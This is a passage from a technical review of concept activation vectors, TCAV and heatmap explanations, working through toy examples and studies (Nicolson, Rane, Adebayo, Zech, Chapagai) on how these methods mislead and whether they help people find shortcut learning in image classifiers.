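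Even when steering works, it does not establish what the vector represents. *From Stories to Features* (2026) built concept vectors from short stories and used them to steer the language model Qwen3-8B. As the steering strength rose from 0.1 to 0.5, words associated with the concept went from 2.26% to 3.99% of the response. But this increase had a rank correlation of only 0.36 with how well the steering worked, so a model can use more of a concept's vocabulary without expressing the concept much better.

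The names of the vectors matter most when they refer to mental states. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic found representations of emotion concepts in the company's language model Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026), an outside assessment, describes 171 of these representations, including "curiosity" and "desperation", which follow the emotional tone of a conversation and causally influence the output. Anthropic's researchers use the term "functional emotions" but do not claim that the model feels anything. The assessment accepts that the representations influence the output but finds the evidence for calling them functional emotions mixed, because they do not reorganise attention, decision speed and motivation as emotions do in animals and people.

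## When does a TCAV score mislead?

An analyst names a CAV after the concept she wants her example pictures to show, but its direction depends on everything that distinguishes those pictures from the negative examples. Suppose a layer has two activations, the first high for stripes and the second high for grass. The analyst's pictures of striped things show deckchairs and parasols on lawns, so their activations average $(1, 1)$. Her negative examples are random photos that rarely show stripes or grass, and their activations average $(0, 0)$. The difference of means is $(1, 1)$, and scaling it to unit length gives the CAV $(0.71, 0.71)$.

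Now suppose the network recognises zebras only by the grass around them. The zebra score then has the gradient $(0, 1)$ in every photo, and the sensitivity to "striped" is

$$s = 0\times 0.71+1\times 0.71=0.71$$

Every sensitivity is positive, so the TCAV score for "striped" is 1, although stripes have no effect on the zebra score. A network that used only the stripes would have the gradient $(1, 0)$ and get the same result. The TCAV score can also indicate the wrong direction of effect. If the gradient is $(1, -2)$, stripes raise the zebra score, but the sensitivity is −0.71 and the TCAV score is 0.

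The analyst can avoid these errors by using photos of lawns without stripes as the negative examples. The activations for these photos average $(0, 1)$. With the same network and striped pictures as before, the CAV becomes $(1, 0)$, and the sensitivity of the network that uses only grass falls to zero.

### The choice of pictures

Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025), in *Concept Activation Vectors*, treat a CAV as a random vector, because it depends on which pictures the analyst happens to draw. For the difference of means, the average CAV over all possible draws is

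$$\mathbb{E}[v]=\mu_{\text{concept}}-\mu_{\text{negative}}$$

where each $\mu$ is the average activation vector of the source from which the pictures come. The negative examples count just as much as the concept examples. More negatives from the same source give a better estimate of $\mu_{\text{negative}}$, but they don't change it. In the lawn example, a million random photos would still produce a CAV halfway between stripes and grass.

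The collection that random photos are drawn from also affects the CAV. In a collection of farm animals, a random photo usually shows grass, so the CAV for "striped" would be close to $(1, 0)$, while in a collection of indoor scenes it would be close to $(1, 1)$. Schnoor and colleagues call the choice of non-concept examples "rather arbitrary" and say that earlier work largely overlooked it. They also show that someone can deliberately manipulate TCAV scores.

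The choice of concept pictures also affects the score. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) found that different sets of concept pictures led to very different explanations, and they doubt that an explanation holds beyond the set that produced it. In their summary of that work, Wenkmann and Garreau add that CAVs for the same concept can have a low cosine similarity if they come from different sets. A TCAV score for "striped" is therefore a result about one collection of striped pictures, and an analyst should repeat the test with pictures from another source before making a claim about stripes in general.

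### What repeated runs can establish

Kim and colleagues' significance test uses new negatives in every run but reuses the same concept pictures. In the lawn example, every run produces a CAV close to $(0.71, 0.71)$ and a TCAV score of 1, so "striped" passes easily. The test correctly shows that the result does not depend on which random photos the analyst drew, but because the same lawns appear in every run, it cannot show whether the stripes or the grass produced the score.

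Wenkmann and Garreau worked out how much a CAV varies between such runs. They hold the concept pictures fixed and let the number of random examples $N$ grow. For CAVs from logistic regression, and under some technical conditions, they prove that

$$\sqrt{N}\,(v_N-v_\infty)\to\mathcal{N}(0,\Sigma)$$

Here $v_N$ is the CAV from $N$ random examples, and $v_\infty$ is the vector it approaches as $N$ grows. The right-hand side is a normal distribution whose covariance $\Sigma$ doesn't depend on $N$. The variance of the CAV therefore shrinks roughly as $1/N$, so ten times as many random examples reduce it to about a tenth. Their experiments with between 10 and 300 random examples agreed with this for image, tabular, text and combined image-text models. They derived similar results for SVMs and the difference of means. In their comparison on tabular data, the difference of means gave the most stable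 CAV for a given amount of computing time.

In most of these experiments the TCAV score hardly became more stable, probably because sensitivities near zero kept changing sign. The lawn example with corrected negatives is an extreme case. The ideal CAV is $(1, 0)$, but one run might give $(1, 0.02)$ and another $(1, -0.02)$. For the network that uses only grass, the first run has a TCAV score of 1 and the second a score of 0. With more negatives the error of 0.02 shrinks, but its sign is still random. Over many runs the scores average about 0.5, as they should.

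This averaging works only if the concept pictures contain exactly as much grass as the negatives do on average. Suppose the analyst's 50 striped pictures happen to contain slightly more, with an average of $(1, 1.02)$. As she adds negatives, the CAV approaches $(1, 0.02)$ in every run. Every TCAV score is then 1, so adding negatives makes the influence of "striped" look highly significant when the result comes entirely from a chance surplus of grass.

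The formula that Schnoor and colleagues derive for the covariance of the difference of means shows how much of the uncertainty the runs leave out:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(v)=\frac{\Sigma_{\text{concept}}}{n_{\text{concept}}}+\frac{\Sigma_{\text{negative}}}{n_{\text{negative}}}$$

With 50 concept pictures, 1,000 negatives and a variance of 1 in both groups, the term for the concept pictures is 0.02 and the term for the negatives is 0.001. Changing only the negatives between runs therefore measures less than 5% of the total. An analyst could estimate the rest by drawing a different subset of concept pictures for each run. This would detect a chance surplus of grass in the concept pictures, but it would not help if every striped picture she has shows a lawn.

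### Scores that differ between layers

An analyst also has to choose a layer. Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, examined how CAVs depend on the layer, on related concepts and on the position of the concept in the picture. They call two CAVs from different layers consistent if a push along either has the same effect on the network. If $f$ is the part of the network between the two layers, every picture has to satisfy

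$$f(a_1+v_1)=a_2+v_2$$

where $a_1$ and $a_2$ are the picture's activations in the earlier and the later layer, and $v_1$ and $v_2$ are the CAVs.

A single ReLU is enough to rule out a consistent pair of vectors. Suppose $v_1$ raises an activation by 1 just before a ReLU. If the activation was 3, the output rises from 3 to 4, but if it was −3, the output stays at 0, so no fixed $v_2$ can match both cases. Nicolson and colleagues prove that, for smooth $f$, consistent vectors exist only if $f$ is the sum of a linear function and a function that is periodic along $v_1$. They consider it unlikely that a network computes such a function.

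They also measured the mismatch for "striped" in a ResNet-50. The CAVs from two layers matched each other better than random directions did, but not exactly. Even the best vector they could find in the later layer left some error. They suspect that CAVs from different layers capture different parts of a concept. This is supported by images generated to activate the CAV for "car", which showed box-like shapes in earlier layers and recognisable sections of cars in later ones.

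Nicolson and colleagues built a synthetic dataset, Elements, to compare TCAV scores with a known answer. Each picture contains four objects that vary in colour, shape, texture, size, brightness and position. The classes are combinations such as "striped triangles" or "solid red squares", and a picture can belong to several classes. A network can reach high accuracy only if it uses the right properties, and their small convolutional network classified 99.98% of new pictures correctly.

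The TCAV score for "cross" indicated a positive influence on "solid red squares" in one layer and a negative influence in the next. The CAV classifiers for shapes were over 93% accurate in each layer tested, so accuracy gave no reason to prefer one layer. The positive score is probably the misleading one, because a cross is not evidence for a square. An analyst studying an ordinary network would have no known answer to check the scores against. In the ResNet-50, "striped" appeared to raise the scores for "tiger" and "leopard" in a late layer, while the TCAV scores in earlier layers suggested no influence. The classifiers there were over 96% accurate.

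Nicolson and colleagues measure the agreement between layers with

$$S=|2(q-0.5)|$$

where $q$ is the share of layers whose TCAV score is above the average score of random CAVs. If six of eight layers are above it, $q$ is 0.75 and $S$ is 0.5. The mean was 0.84 for Elements and 0.87 for a selection of 16 concepts and six classes in the ResNet-50, so most layers usually agreed on the direction of the influence. But $S$ was 0.5 or lower for 23% of the combinations of class and concept in Elements and for 14% in the ResNet-50. An analyst who tests only one layer can't know whether hers is one of these.

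### Concepts that share a direction

In the lawn example, photos with grass have a higher dot product with the CAV for "striped" than photos without it. Nicolson and colleagues call such a CAV entangled with the other concept, here grass. Entanglement can come from the example pictures, as in this case, or from the network's training data.

They trained networks on three versions of Elements. In the first, every combination of colour, shape and texture was equally likely. In the second, only triangles could be red, but triangles could also be other colours. In the third, all triangles were red and nothing else was. The CAVs for "red" and "triangle" showed no positive similarity in the first network and a slight one in the second. In the third, they were almost as similar as repeated CAVs for the same concept.

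In Elements, the CAVs for different colours often had a negative similarity. Each object can have only one colour, so red is evidence against blue and green, and moving towards "red" also means moving away from both. The effect was weaker in a version with six colours instead of three, and Nicolson and colleagues expect it to be rarer in natural photos, where concepts seldom strictly exclude each other.

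In the first network, only "stripes" and "triangle" had high TCAV scores for "striped triangles" across several layers. In the second, "red" also scored high. Nicolson and colleagues consider this misleading, because the network recognised all 2,374 test pictures with striped triangles, whatever their colour. The high score for "red" would then come from the overlap between the two CAVs.

Their evidence shows that the network doesn't need red to recognise a striped triangle, but not quite that red has no influence. When only triangles can be red, the colour is valid evidence for a triangle, so red could raise the class score slightly without causing errors. Recolouring the triangles in a picture and comparing the class scores would show whether it does.

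For ordinary photos, similarities between CAVs can reveal problems with the examples. In the ResNet-50, the CAV for "sidewalk" was most similar to those for "bicycle", "road" and "hedge". Many of the concept pictures show a hedge beside a path or a road, which would explain the similarity to "hedge".

### Concepts tied to a position

A CAV for a convolutional layer has a separate number for each cell of each feature map, so it can depend on where the concept appears. Suppose a layer has one feature map for stripes with two cells, left and right. If every concept picture has its stripes on the left, the CAV is $(1, 0)$. If the network's class score depends only on stripes on the right, the gradient is $(0, 1)$ and the sensitivity is zero, even though the network relies on stripes.

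To make such a bias visible, Nicolson and colleagues arrange the CAV back into the grid of the layer and compute its length at every position:

$$n_{ij}=\sqrt{\sum_k v_{ijk}^2}$$

where $k$ runs over the feature maps. Where this spatial norm is close to zero, the gradients contribute almost nothing to the TCAV score. For concept pictures with stripes in all positions, the average norm over many CAVs was even across the grid. Single CAVs still had uneven patterns, which changed with the negatives and cancelled out in the average. For pictures with the concept on only one side, the norms were concentrated on that side.

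This dependence also makes it possible to test whether a network treats a concept the same way wherever it appears, by comparing TCAV scores for different locations. Nicolson and colleagues trained a network with classes such as "striped triangles on the left" and fitted separate CAVs to stripes on the left and stripes on the right. For this class, the left CAV had a high TCAV score, while the right CAV's score often didn't differ significantly from those of random CAVs. They found a similar but smaller difference in a vision transformer, a result they call preliminary.

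### The melanoma classifier

An earlier study of skin cancer diagnosis had used CAVs from a single layer. Its images are not public, so Nicolson and colleagues ran their checks on a similar case. They trained a ResNet-50 to recognise melanoma, and it scored a random melanoma image higher than a random benign one 91% of the time. Their concepts included 12 clinical signs labelled by experts, such as regular and irregular blood vessels, and three possible shortcuts they labelled themselves: dark corners, dark borders and rulers. They used 70 images and 30 CAVs for each concept.

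The TCAV scores for many clinical signs agreed across layers, and irregular or atypical signs had high scores for melanoma, as a dermatologist would expect. By this measure, the shortcuts often had no significant influence. Someone who saw only these scores might well have concluded that the network worked much like a human expert.

However, the CAVs behind the clinical scores were poor. With random pictures as negatives, the classifiers correctly judged whether a clinical sign was present in only 50% to 65% of new pictures, and guessing gives 50%. Nicolson and colleagues then replaced the random negatives with pictures in which the experts had marked the sign as absent. Accuracy rose to between 60% and 75%, still well below the 80% to 90% for the shortcuts.

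With these negatives, the CAVs for "regular" and "irregular" were often the most similar pair, although the words describe opposites and their CAVs should point in different directions. The CAV for regular blood vessels had a similarity of 0.11 with the one for irregular vessels and zero or less with all the others. Nicolson and colleagues suspect that the shared set of negatives was the cause. The difference of means makes this plausible, because both CAVs point away from pictures without visible vessels and so both partly represent "has visible vessels". A relative CAV, with regular vessels as the negatives for irregular ones, would remove that common part.

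The researchers concluded that neither set of clinical CAVs could produce meaningful TCAV scores, even though the scores looked similar with both kinds of negatives. Agreement between layers and between negative sets therefore does not prove that a CAV represents its concept.

Ramaswamy and colleagues raise a related objection to concept explanations in general. They found that the concepts are often harder to learn than the classes they are supposed to explain. If irregular vessels are harder to recognise than melanoma, the network may well recognise melanoma by some easier route. They therefore recommend using only concepts that are easy to learn. This is sensible, but it can exclude a concept that the network uses, because a concept that is hard for a CAV classifier to learn may be easier for the network. The melanoma network learned from thousands of images, while each CAV classifier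 had 70 pictures of its concept and could draw only a flat boundary.

The CAVs for the shortcuts were accurate, but few of their results were clear. The spatial norms for dark corners were high in the corners, as expected. For dark borders they were high only at the top, which suggested that the borders in the example pictures were unevenly placed. When Nicolson and colleagues flipped the pictures at random, the CAVs became more accurate and more of the scores became significant, although the norms hardly changed. The evidence that dark corners influenced the network was weak. The ruler appeared to raise the melanoma score in one layer and lower it in another, and the accuracies of the two CAVs differed by less than one percentage point, so there was no basis for choosing between the two results.

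Nicolson and colleagues recommend that analysts not only test accuracy and significance but also fit CAVs in several layers, check that the similarities between related concepts make sense, and plot the spatial norms. Almost none of the medical imaging and computer vision papers they reviewed had made such checks, though a few used more than one layer. They do not think analysts should give up CAVs, and they note that the same properties can reveal associations the network has learned.

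### Directions fitted to noise

A CAV can go wrong even if the two sets of pictures differ only in the concept. Suppose the first activation responds to stripes and to brightness, and the second responds only to brightness:

$$a_1=\text{stripes}+\text{brightness},\qquad a_2=\text{brightness}$$

Suppose a layer has two activations, $a_1$ and $a_2$. Brightness raises both equally, while stripes raise only $a_1$. Brightness varies from picture to picture but has the same average in the striped and comparison sets. The best way to detect stripes is to compute $a_1-a_2$, which cancels the brightness, so a linear classifier would give the CAV $(0.71, -0.71)$. If the class score depends only on $a_2$, with gradient $(0, 1)$, its sensitivity to the CAV is −0.71 in every picture. The TCAV score is the fraction of pictures with positive sensitivity, so it is 0. This suggests that stripes lower the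 class score, but adding stripes to a picture would change only $a_1$ and leave the class score unchanged.

*Navigating Neural Space* (2022) calls the brightness in such a case a distractor: a signal that has nothing to do with the concept but helps the classifier to separate the two sets. Its remedy is the pattern-based CAV. Instead of predicting the concept from the activations, it predicts the activations from the concept. If $y_i$ is 1 for a concept picture and −1 for a negative example, and the activations are centred so that they average zero, the method looks for the vector $w$ that minimises

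$$\sum_i\lVert a(x_i)-y_i w\rVert^2$$

When the two sets are the same size, the solution points along the difference of their means, as Schnoor and colleagues note. In the example, only the average of $a_1$ differs between the sets, so the CAV is $(1, 0)$ and the sensitivity is correctly zero. *Navigating Neural Space* reports benefits for measuring sensitivity and for correcting networks that rely on shortcuts, in tests with hand X-rays, skin images and synthetic birds.

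The lawn example also used the difference of means and still gave the wrong answer. A pattern-based CAV ignores signals that have the same average in the concept pictures and the negatives, but it includes grass if the concept pictures contain more of it.

### Weak signals in transformers

In a transformer, the analyst also has to decide which tokens to use. *The SuperActivator Mechanism* measured how strongly each token points along a concept vector, and found that scores for tokens inside regions labelled with the concept largely overlapped with scores for tokens from pictures without it. In a set of photos with labelled surfaces, even in the layers that separated the two groups best, on average only about 40% of the tokens inside the region scored higher than 98% of the tokens from pictures without the concept. In a photo of a dog reflected in a car mirror, tokens on the dog scored fairly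 high for "person" as well as for "animal".

The reliable signal was in a few tokens with extreme values, and most pictures with a concept contained at least one of them. Detection worked best when the threshold admitted only the top 5% to 10% of the values from labelled regions. Lower thresholds produced too many false alarms. On everyday photos, judging a picture by its strongest token gave an F1 score of 0.83, compared with 0.67 for the average over all tokens and 0.57 for the class token. F1 combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of concepts found, and a perfect score is 1.

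The paper explains this with a simplified attention layer that reads and writes along the concept vector. A token with a strong signal gives more weight to other tokens with strong signals and adds their values to its own, so the gap between the highest values and the rest grows. After enough layers the strongest tokens become alike again, but real networks appear to have too few layers for that to happen.

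These tests check whether a concept is present, not whether it influences a class score. They matter for TCAV because averaging all of an image's tokens before fitting a CAV mixes a few clear signals with many uninformative ones. This averaging could make the resulting classifier inaccurate even if the network represents the concept well.

### Dividing the credit between concepts

*ICON decomposition* (Rane, Simnacher and colleagues, 2026) traces many of these errors to testing one concept at a time. If a network relies on grass, any concept that often appears with grass will get some of the credit. The paper's method, ICON, analyses all the concepts together, along with the class label that the network is meant to predict. It needs a set of pictures labelled for every concept.

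ICON first finds the combination of concepts and the combination of activations that vary together most strongly. It removes this component and repeats the search on what remains until a new component adds very little. It then divides the variance that the concepts explain in each component, starting with the concept with the largest weight. Each later concept gets only what it adds to those before it. Suppose grass alone explains 40% of the variance, stripes alone 30%, and both together 45%. If grass has the larger weight, it gets 40% and stripes get 5%. If stripes have the larger weight, they get 30% and grass gets 15%.

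The data cannot show who deserves the shared 25%, as Rane and colleagues acknowledge. They give it to the stronger concept by convention, because this reduces false alarms. For a whole layer, the shares add up to 1:

$$\sum_k \text{share}_k+\text{unexplained}=1$$

TCAV has no equivalent of the unexplained share. A large unexplained share may mean that the analyst left out an important concept, or that the layer represents her concepts in a way a linear method can't capture.

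Rane and colleagues tested ICON on simulated pictures for which they could calculate the correct shares. On a scale where 0 is perfect and 1 is completely wrong, ICON's error in the last hidden layer was 0.22, compared with 0.39 for the best of seven other methods. They also included concepts that had no influence on the pictures but correlated with some that did. As the correlation rose from 0 to 0.6, the importance that linear probes assigned to these irrelevant concepts grew by a factor of 8 to 12. With ICON, it grew by a factor of at most 1.2.

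They then audited a skin cancer classifier trained on images without the dark rim of a microscope lens. They added the rim to more and more of the melanoma pictures in the auditing set, until its correlation with melanoma reached 0.94. In the last two layers, ICON always assigned the rim less than 1% of the total importance. The share assigned by the linear probe rose to 12%. The TCAV-based scores fluctuated but stayed high with both ordinary and pattern-based CAVs, so using pattern-based CAVs did not prevent false alarms from correlated concepts.

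The comparison is somewhat unfair to TCAV. One of the two layers consists of the class scores, where each CAV can only have a TCAV score of 0 or 1. Rane and colleagues measure importance by the distance from 0.5, so nearly every concept looks as important as possible in that layer. They also assume that a network can't depend on something it never saw in training. But it could still react to an unfamiliar dark rim, for example because it has learned to use other dark edges, so some of the sensitivity that TCAV measured may have been real.

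Rane and colleagues applied ICON to a network that predicted binge drinking from brain scans with 60% accuracy. ICON identified the participants' sex as the main concept in the network's output. The linear probe also ranked sex highly, but it assigned importance to several health-related concepts too. To check ICON's result, the researchers retrained the network on data in which sex no longer correlated with drinking. Accuracy fell to 53%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. This suggests that most of the network's apparent success came from relying on sex. For a second network, which estimated a person's age from brain scans, ICON attributed about 77% of the variation in the output to actual age and left about 22% unexplained.

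Unlike TCAV, ICON uses no gradients. It measures how much of a layer's variation goes along with each concept, whether or not later layers use that concept. Rane and colleagues therefore track each concept's share of the variation from layer to layer and take a concept seriously if it remains important up to the output. In the lawn example, this would work only if the auditing set also contained stripes without grass and grass without stripes. Because ICON measures only correlations, they advise testing any concept found to be important in a further experiment, such as checking the network on pictures where the usual correlation is absent.

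## Do these explanations help people find shortcuts and errors?

Heatmaps and concept scores have helped people confirm shortcuts they already suspected or could see in the picture, but have helped much less when nobody knew what the shortcut was. Researchers have also tested whether a heatmap can warn a doctor that a particular prediction is wrong. So far, heatmaps have added almost nothing beyond the network's own confidence.

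### The doctor and nurse classifier

Selvaraju and colleagues report using Grad-CAM to find and reduce a gender bias in an image classifier. They trained a VGG-16 to tell doctors from nurses, using the top 250 results for each class from an image search engine. The network did well on other pictures from the search engine but reached only 82% accuracy in a further test. The Grad-CAM heatmaps covered the person's face and hairstyle, and the network had classified several female doctors as nurses and male nurses as doctors. In the search results, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. They then added female doctors and male nurses to the training set, keeping the number of pictures per class the same. The retrained network reached 90% accuracy on a more balanced test set.

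An analyst can count the men and women in 500 pictures without a heatmap. The count shows that a classifier that used only gender would be right on about 85.5% of pictures like these (the average of 78% and 93%), but on only 50% of a test set with equal numbers of men and women in each class. The count doesn't show whether the network uses gender, because the two sets of pictures may also differ in clothing or background, and an analyst can only count what she has thought of. The heatmaps narrowed the search to the face and hair.

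The heatmaps did not show that gender was the cause, because a network that relied on age could have produced the same bright faces. The misclassified female doctors and male nurses are better evidence, and comparing error rates for men and women would have revealed the problem without any heatmap. The improvement after rebalancing the training pictures supports the diagnosis. A stronger test would also retrain a network on the same number of new pictures chosen without regard to gender, since adding pictures might help by itself.

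### What online workers could tell from the pictures

Selvaraju and colleagues also ran two studies with Amazon Mechanical Turk workers. Both used Guided Grad-CAM, which combines Grad-CAM with Guided Backpropagation to produce a sharper image, so neither tested ordinary Grad-CAM heatmaps.

In the first study, 43 workers saw explanations of photos that contained exactly two kinds of object, and they named the kind that each explanation showed. They were right 61.23% of the time with Guided Grad-CAM, 53.33% with Deconvolution (another pixel-level method) and 44.44% with Guided Backpropagation. Guided Grad-CAM's lead over Guided Backpropagation was almost 17 percentage points, but its lead over guessing, which would give 50%, was only about 11.

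In the second study, 54 workers compared explanations from two networks, VGG-16 and the less accurate AlexNet, for photos that both classified correctly. They rated which network seemed more reliable on a scale from −2 to 2, where 2 meant VGG-16 was clearly better. The average rating was 1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM and 1.00 with Guided Backpropagation. Selvaraju and colleagues conclude that the explanations can help people trust the better network.

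Most of this effect was present without Grad-CAM, since Guided Backpropagation alone reached 1.00. Both methods also failed the randomisation test, so their pictures show little about what a network has learned. The workers may have preferred VGG-16 because its architecture produces cleaner pictures. The study compared only one pair of networks, so it cannot distinguish this from a real insight into the networks' reasons.

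### Shortcuts that nobody has named

*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) asks whether an explanation could alert an engineer to a shortcut she doesn't know about. In its example, she receives a network for detecting arthritis in knee X-rays that relies on a hospital's tag in the corner of the pictures.

To find out, they built networks with known shortcuts for three tasks: estimating bone age from hand X-rays, classifying knee X-rays and recognising dog breeds. They added a tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to the training pictures of one class. They then added the same feature to test pictures the network had assigned to other classes. If the network reassigned more than 85% of these to the class with the shortcut, they counted it as relying on the shortcut. They counted a network as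 normal if it reassigned fewer than 10%, for every class and all three shortcuts.

The study tested four pixel-level heatmap methods (plain gradients, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients and Guided Backpropagation) but not Grad-CAM. It compared the maps using SSIM, the visual similarity measure used in the randomisation tests. Adebayo and colleagues treat values of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. The table gives the range across the four methods for the tag.

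| What the study compared | Hand X-rays | Knee X-rays | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tag's position and the map of a network that relied on the tag | 0.65–0.81 | 0.47–0.76 | 0.71–0.88 |
| The tag's position and the map of a normal network | 0.46–0.61 | 0.41–0.63 | 0.73–0.81 |
| The maps of both networks for pictures without a tag | 0.35–0.75 | 0.32–0.66 | 0.39–0.64 |

The heatmaps marked the tag fairly well when the network relied on it, but they also marked it when the network did not. On the dog photos, plain gradients matched the tag slightly better for the normal network (0.76) than for the network with the shortcut (0.71), so a bright tag was not evidence that the network used it.

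An engineer who doesn't know about the tag might only view pictures without it, and no heatmap of such a picture can show the tag. For every method except Guided Backpropagation, the values in the last row are 0.42 or lower, which means the maps differed from those of a normal network. She could notice this only if she had a normal network for comparison, and the difference would not tell her what the shortcut was. With the blurred background, none of the methods reliably revealed the shortcut, even in pictures that contained it.

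TCAV also detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them, with fewer false alarms than the heatmaps, but it missed the blur even when they tested for it. When they tested only the other concepts, the scores for a network with a shortcut did not differ significantly from those for a normal network.

Adebayo and colleagues then tested 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before. The participants rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Only one of two groups received a warning about possible shortcuts. The table gives the median ratings.

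| Explanation | Normal network, no warning | Shortcut, no warning | Normal network, warning | Shortcut, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only participants who had both the warning and the TCAV scores tended to reject the faulty network. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods was effective for people who did not know about the shortcut. Still, unwarned participants without an explanation gave both networks a 4, while those who saw SmoothGrad or TCAV gave the faulty network a median rating one point below that of the normal one. But a 3 is the middle of the scale, so they might well have accepted the faulty network.

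*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues, more hopefully, that some explanations may be able to detect unknown shortcuts, and proposes a measure for comparing all types of explanation on this task. Even if a measure can detect a difference between explanations, a person may not notice it or know what caused it.

### Sorting heatmaps and correcting the network

Spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy) automatically groups the heatmaps of many pictures by similarity, so an analyst does not have to view them one by one. One group might contain horse photos whose heatmaps highlight a watermark in the corner. The analyst does not have to suspect the watermark beforehand, but must still work out what the pictures in a group have in common.

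Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested SpRAy together with five methods for correcting a network that relies on a shortcut. They chose conditions they consider realistic for medicine, with few pictures and a shortcut that went together with the class in nearly all of them. The same pattern held in the validation pictures, which developers use to choose between versions of a network, so a network that relies on the shortcut looks accurate on them.

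Four of the five correction methods require knowing which pictures contain the shortcut. Two of these four use a CAV for the shortcut. One removes the part of each activation vector that points along the CAV, which could also remove useful evidence if the CAV is entangled with another concept. The other retrains the network with a penalty for sensitivity to the CAV. The other two of the four use no explanations. One trains the network to do well on the group of pictures where it does worst, such as horses without a watermark, and the other retrains only the last layer on a small balanced set. The fifth method, Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation, changes pictures slightly so that the network's decision flips, then adds the changed pictures to the training set.

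Explanation-based methods generally corrected shortcuts better than the others, and Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation was the most consistent. Finding the shortcuts was harder than correcting them. SpRAy performed poorly with complex features and very small groups, and labelling the pictures by hand is often infeasible. Delzer and Bender also found that the validation sets contained too few rare pictures to choose reliably between versions of a corrected network.

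### Hospital markers in chest X-rays

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) studied a naturally occurring shortcut in 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital, 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% of those from Indiana.

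The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a random X-ray with pneumonia gets a higher score than a random one without it. Guessing gives 0.5. A rule that ranked X-rays only by hospital had an AUC of 0.861 on the combined test set from Mount Sinai and NIH. A network trained on X-rays from both hospitals reached 0.931 on this set, but only 0.805 on Mount Sinai's X-rays alone, 0.733 on NIH's alone and 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana.

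Zech and colleagues found that the network relied more on the hospital as a shortcut when the hospital better predicted the diagnosis. They tested this by selecting training sets with different pneumonia rates. When the rate was 5% at both Mount Sinai and NIH, the AUC was 0.739 on new X-rays from these hospitals and 0.732 on X-rays from Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 at these hospitals and fell to 0.641 in Indiana.

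To find out how a network could recognise the hospital, the researchers trained a second network to name the hospital system each X-ray came from. It was right on 99.95% of the NIH X-rays. Its CAM heatmaps were especially bright in the corners, where technicians place a metal token that marks the left or right side of the body.

But the network could identify NIH without the token, since on average 35.7 of the 49 cells in the heatmap's grid were each enough to do so with at least 95% certainty. Most of the image therefore counted as evidence, and the tokens stood out only after Zech and colleagues subtracted the maps for the other two hospitals and then the average of the result. If a shortcut is spread across the whole image, as a scanner's contrast might be, an ordinary heatmap may show no suspicious spot.

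Delzer and Bender cite this as a case where a pneumonia network based its predictions on hospital markers. The heatmaps don't show that, because they explain a different network, which predicted the hospital. The evidence about the pneumonia networks comes from the experiment with different pneumonia rates.

Another network correctly identified whether each of 6,254 test X-rays came from Mount Sinai's wards or its emergency department. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the archive stored the emergency X-rays with black and white reversed and with distinctive text. Zech and colleagues discovered this only by looking through the X-rays themselves.

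### Heatmaps compared with radiologists

Chapagai and colleagues compared Grad-CAM with radiologists on a benchmark of 520 findings in X-rays from Stanford Hospital. Some radiologists had outlined each finding, and others had marked its most representative point. The radiologists' points fell inside the outline 88.8% of the time. The peak of the Grad-CAM heatmap fell inside it for 57.5% of the findings with DenseNet-121, a convolutional network, and for 38.1% with ViT-B/16, a transformer.

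The results varied widely between abnormalities. An enlarged heart is big and in a predictable place, and with DenseNet-121, the heatmap's peak was in the right place for 96.4% of cases at NIH. For pleural thickening (a thickened lining of the lungs), it was in the right place for only 5.3% of cases at two hospitals in Hanoi.

These figures measure localisation, so a miss may come from the network rather than the heatmap. DenseNet-121 uses average pooling, so its Grad-CAM map shows exactly which grid cells raised the score. Where the peak missed the finding, either the strongest evidence came from elsewhere or the coarse 10-by-10 grid misplaced it. The network had also failed to report some of the findings. The peak was inside the outline for 54.1% of all 827 outlined findings from Stanford, and for 68.7% of those that DenseNet-121 did report.

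### Can a heatmap flag an error at a new hospital?

Chapagai and colleagues mainly asked whether a heatmap can reveal that a prediction is wrong when nobody knows the right answer. They trained both networks at NIH and tested them on new X-rays from NIH, Stanford and Hanoi, with up to 12 possible findings per X-ray and 303,768 decisions per network. Between 47% and 66% of the findings the networks reported were false alarms, depending on the network and the hospital.

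If a heatmap is bright outside the chest, a doctor might distrust the finding. Chapagai and colleagues measured chest concentration, which rises as more of the heatmap falls on the chest. They then calculated the probability that a correctly reported finding has a higher concentration than a false alarm, where 0.5 means that concentration is no better than chance at telling them apart. They did the same for the network's confidence, measured by how far its output was from the threshold for reporting a finding. Finally, they added chest concentration to a detector that already used confidence and the agreement between the network's outputs for the X-ray and its mirror image. The table gives the results for DenseNet-121.

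| Test hospital | Chest concentration alone | Confidence alone | Change from adding chest concentration |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.484 | 0.646 | +0.002 |
| Stanford | 0.487 | 0.607 | −0.009 |
| Hanoi | 0.618 | 0.685 | −0.023 |

For ViT-B/16, chest concentration alone scored between 0.522 and 0.536, and adding it improved the detector by at most 0.005. The confidence intervals rule out an improvement of more than 0.011 for either network at any of the hospitals.

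Chapagai and colleagues explain that a confident false alarm, like a correct detection, comes from strong evidence for the finding within the chest. Both networks' heatmaps had passed the randomisation test, so they depended on what the networks had learned, but they did not show whether a prediction was correct.

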